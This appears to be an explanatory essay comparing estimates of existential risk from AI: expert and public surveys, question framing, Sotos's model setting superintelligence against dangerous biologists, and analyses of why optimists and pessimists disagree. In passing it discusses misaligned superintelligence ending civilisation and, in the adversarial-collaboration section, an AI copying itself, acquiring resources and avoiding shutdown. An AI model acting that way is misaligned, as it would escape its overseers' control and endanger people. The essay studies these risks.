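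Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that speed matters because faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Their estimates for AI therefore include a judgement about institutions, and the gap between 2 percent and 10 percent partly reflects different forecasts of how badly people would cope.

For smaller harms, the panel's median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70 percent and the public 35 percent. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert also gave a roughly 25 percent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. That would be a political failure, with rapid AI progress as a contributing cause.

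Combining the two scenarios into a single risk requires a probability of rapid progress. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), gave a figure of 23 percent, but this was the panellists' estimate of what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario, not the probability of that scenario. Someone who is 90 percent sure that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. Readers disputed the report's wording in the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected it. The overall risk has still not been calculated.

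### Different questions, different people

In 2023, Katja Grace's team at AI Impacts wrote to every researcher it could contact who had published in one of six leading AI venues. Of about 20,000 people, 2,778 responded. Nearly all of them answered one of three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 percent when the question was about the effects of AI advances in general, with or without a hundred-year limit, and 10 percent when it was specifically about the effects of people being unable to control advanced AI.

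Those answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Different people answered each version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the wording plainly changed how they thought about the danger. A reader should allow for errors of well over a factor of two in such estimates.

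A median also does not show how widely the answers varied. A minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean for the general version of the question to 16.2 percent. Scher and colleagues note that, on another question in the survey, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey for how it framed the question. A more common suspicion is that worried researchers were more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers this fairly well. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", about 95 percent of people who started the survey finished it, and respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent. The response rate was only 15 percent, so some bias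 could remain, but it is hard to see how activists could have produced that median. Grace does concede that nobody knows how much of the 5 percent is literal extinction, and some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind.

In a separate experiment, researchers first gave people examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The participants' estimates of the chance of extinction fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. Grace replies that somebody who meant one in a million would have written 0 or 1 percent on an ordinary form, not 5. Her reply is reasonable, and AI Impacts knows of only one such experiment. Still, if an effect even a hundredth as large were common, the survey figures would be worth very little.

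The estimates depend on who answers at least as much as on how the question is worded. The AI authors' median was 5 percent. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave 25 percent for much the same event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard debate had a median between 40 and 60 percent before anyone had spoken. People usually go to such events because the subject worries them. But ignorance of the arguments can also bias an estimate. In one survey of AI experts, only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least concerned were the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who are already worried are more likely to learn them.

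Individual researchers' figures differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 percent, Hinton at 10 to 20 percent and LeCun at under 0.01 percent. But such figures refer to different events. Amodei's 10 to 25 percent is the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, which need not kill everyone. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10 percent for extinction and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50 percent, with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

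These estimates depend heavily on the period they cover. Hubinger's estimate of more than one in ten is for a single decade. If the risk stayed at exactly one in ten per decade until 2100, the total would be about 54 percent. Hubinger may well expect the danger to fall after the next few years, so it would be wrong to attribute that total to him. It would be just as wrong to quote his 10 percent beside Ord's as though they agreed, because the two estimates cover different periods.

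### Sotos's model

Sotos approached the comparison by calculation. In his model, N people can each end civilisation, and each has the same probability P of doing so in any year, whatever the others do. Civilisation gets through a year only if all of them fail to end it, so its chance of lasting y years is (1 − P)^(Ny). Setting that equal to one half gives the median survival time:

median survival = ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P))

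Sotos's main example assumes that 3,000 molecular biologists know how to make a microbe that would bring down civilisation, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing it. Civilisation's median survival time is then 231 years. Adding a superintelligence as dangerous as one of the biologists shortens the median by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is only 23 years, and the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours. Sotos concludes that the arrival of the first superintelligence might matter no more than that of one more biologist.

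Sotos anticipates the objection that a superintelligence would be more dangerous than one biologist, and shows how to count a more dangerous actor. When each actor's chance of ending civilisation is small, the combined risk is very nearly the sum of those chances, so an actor a hundred times as dangerous as a biologist counts as a hundred biologists. He considers a "massively more murderous" machine with a 5 percent chance of ending civilisation each year, equivalent to 50,000 biologists.

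Sotos doesn't put that machine back into his main example, but adding this one actor would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. The biologists contribute 0.003 a year and the machine about 0.051, so the median becomes 0.693 / 0.054.

The table gives the median survival time for different numbers of biologists, all with Sotos's one-in-a-million chance.

| Biologists | No superintelligence | One that is 100 times as dangerous as a biologist | One with a 5% chance each year |
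|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 224 years | 13 years |
| 30,000 | 23.1 years | 23.0 years | 8.5 years |
| 180,000 | 3.9 years | 3.8 years | 3.0 years |

The 5 percent is deliberately high. Sotos adapted it from a 2008 survey in which researchers gave a 5 percent chance that a superintelligence would kill a billion people before 2100, but he applied that chance to each year instead of to the whole period. Spread over 92 years, it comes to about 0.056 percent a year, the same risk as 557 biologists. In the first row, that would cut the median from 231 years to 195, a reduction of 36 years, which is far less than 218 years but much more than 28 days.

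Sotos's conclusion therefore depends on people already being extremely dangerous, which he argues they are. About 180,000 people wrote at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of destroying civilisation, its median survival time would be under four years, and even the murderous superintelligence would shorten that by only about ten months.

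But civilisation has survived the eleven years since 2015. The chance of that was about 14 percent if there were 180,000 such people and about 97 percent if there were 3,000, which is decent evidence for the lower figure. The usual objection, that only survivors can make this observation, applies less here than it does to extinction, because a collapse would leave people alive to notice it. Writing five papers on genetics probably does not enable someone to cause a collapse, or else the people who can are much less inclined to do it than Sotos assumes.

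Sotos's example of the very rich supports the same conclusion. He supposes that the work would take a billion dollars, which 2,755 people or families had. If each had a one-in-a-million chance each year, the median would be 251 years. If one of them instead had a 15 percent chance each year, it would be 4.2 years. He offers this as a warning about billionaires, but it also applies to any single actor who is far more dangerous than the rest, as many people think a misaligned superintelligence would be.

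### Independence, the ceiling and AI that helps

Sotos also assumes that the actors' chances are independent, though they all depend on some of the same facts. For example, perhaps no microbe could end civilisation, however skilled its designer. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of this, and otherwise each of the 3,000 biologists has a two-in-a-million chance per year of ending it. The average risk at the start is the same as before, but civilisation now has at least an even chance of never falling to a microbe. There is therefore no date by which it has probably collapsed, whereas with independent chances that date was 231 years away.

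The comparison with AI depends partly on whether the microbe can be made. If it is impossible, the biologists add no risk, and a superintelligence with other means could account for almost all the danger. If it is easy to make, people may make it before a superintelligence does. Averaging the two cases gives a moderate estimate of human risk that is too high for the first and too low for the second.

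A superintelligence would not be independent of the biologists either, because it might teach them, which would raise everyone's P as well as adding one to N. Sotos partly accepts this, since he thinks specialised software will soon enable many more people to make a dangerous microbe.

Sotos has a stronger argument in what he calls a ceiling effect. "No superintelligence can bring more risk than humans leave open," he writes. If people had a 99 percent chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, a machine could add at most one percentage point. But in his main example, the biologists have only about a 6 percent chance of ending civilisation in 20 years, so a machine could add up to 94 points. The ceiling effect is a reason to ignore superintelligence only for someone who already thinks people are almost certain to end civilisation soon.

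It also means that success against one danger makes work on the other more worthwhile. If governments followed Sotos's advice and secured their laboratories, the risk from human failure would fall, and a superintelligence would have more to destroy. Treating the two programmes as competing priorities therefore understates how much they help each other.

The model leaves out the possibility that AI lowers other risks. Suppose the biologists' combined risk is 0.3 percent a year, and AI halves it by detecting outbreaks early and designing vaccines, but adds 0.1 percent of its own. The total falls to 0.25 percent and the median rises from 231 years to 277. AI would then make people safer overall, despite being a serious danger itself. If AI instead added 0.2 percent, the total would rise to 0.35 percent, even with the same benefits.

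Sotos doubts that AI would help this much. He argues that attackers in biology have a lasting advantage because a microbe can spread before anyone has a treatment, and defenders have to prepare for every attack while an attacker needs only one. His argument may hold for microbes, but it doesn't apply to every danger. A better warning system, for example, might prevent a nuclear war even if it couldn't stop any missiles. Nobody has measured how much AI would reduce these dangers, and in Sotos's model, whether it reduces or increases them could determine whether superintelligence shortens or lengthens civilisation's life.

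### What the two sides disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong looked for the source of the disagreement in 493 numbered episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. The podcast features long interviews with scientists, executives and critics of AI. Two language models broke each guest's argument about AI risk into premises, and a third compared the results and produced the final version. The models sorted the premises into five types, such as claims about cause and effect and value judgements.

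The interviews contained 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers paired the optimistic arguments with the pessimistic ones, leaving out pairs by the same speaker, and found that the two arguments contradicted each other in 82 percent of the pairs. They used the models to look for "root" disagreements in each contradictory pair, meaning those that would remain if the speakers settled all the others.

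The table compares how often each type of premise appeared with how often it was at the root of a disagreement.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.1% |

LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, disagree about how fast AI will change and whether people could recover from its mistakes. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they largely agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects capability to grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks people's own AI assistants will block manipulative systems much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because such control would require enormously complex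 software that never failed.

The method has several limits. One host chose all the guests, and the podcast leans towards technology, so the proportions would be different in a parliament or a trade union. The 209 conclusions produced more than 7,500 contradictory pairs, and one talkative guest can appear in many of them. The researchers accounted for that overlap in their error margins and still found an excess of causal and forecasting disputes. Two doctoral students also checked a sample of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. Their check covered what the guests had argued, but not whether the models had correctly identified the root of each disagreement.

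Values are the hardest part to measure, since speakers left about two-fifths of their value judgements unstated and the models had to infer them. The subject of the debate may also have kept their share low, at 11.1 percent, because hardly any guest would defend extinction. If the guests had discussed whether to spend money on superintelligence or on famine, they would have had to say how much future generations count, and the share might have been much higher.

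The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern when it brought together 22 people with very different views of AI for an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) reports that the concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. The two groups spent weeks reading and answering each other's arguments, but neither changed its estimate much.

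The participants then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers ought to change somebody's mind. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The participants expected the answer to narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point. Different evidence would persuade each group, and a finding that alarmed one would strike the other as a problem that engineers could still fix.

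The two groups were closer on the distant future. For the next thousand years, and for a broader set of outcomes that included very low well-being and large falls in population, the sceptics gave a probability of 30 percent and the concerned group 40. So the sceptics were not especially optimistic about AI, but they mainly doubted that the worst harm would come this century or be so complete. With only 22 participants, the exact figures deserve little weight, but the contrast is too large to ignore: the groups' estimates differed more than a hundredfold for this century, and by ten percentage points on the broader, longer-term question.

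### Do such probabilities mean anything?

Some critics object to putting numbers on these risks at all. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because many houses have burned down, but nobody has a record of civilisations that built a superintelligence, and people who estimate the chance of extinction can never learn from having been wrong. On this view, "5 percent" only expresses a feeling, and putting it in a table beside other numbers makes it look more reliable than it is.

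The objection is right that the estimates are imprecise. Some answers doubled when the question became narrower, and the middle 90 percent of the tournament's estimates of extinction from AI ran from about one in a million to 37 percent. Grace, who has run four of the surveys, agrees that the forecasts are unreliable and says people should treat them as rough guides.

Grace replies that governments act on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down. A ministry that spends 90 million pounds on pandemics and 10 million on AI has made a judgement about where the next million would do more good. If its officials refuse to discuss probabilities, they still rely on them, but nobody can examine them. Grace adds that the surveys disproved the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. That finding holds even if every individual estimate is poor.

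People sometimes read too much into the reply. The ministry's budget also depends on what the money can achieve, so it is consistent with many different probabilities. People also don't need an exact figure to reach a view. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, and they are very unlikely to have all had the same number in mind.

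Officials can often manage without a single agreed estimate by checking whether a decision holds across the whole range. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12 percent and the other group put it at 20 percent. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, and assume for simplicity that the catastrophe would kill them all, those chances mean about 10 million and 1.6 billion expected deaths. A safety measure that removed a thousandth of the risk would save about 10,000 lives by the sceptics' estimate and 1.6 million by the other group's. If it cost 100 million dollars, it would be good value on either estimate, at no more than about 10,000 dollars a life. If it cost a trillion dollars, the price would be about 100 million dollars a life on the sceptics' estimate and 600,000 on the other group's, so officials would have to decide which group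 to believe.
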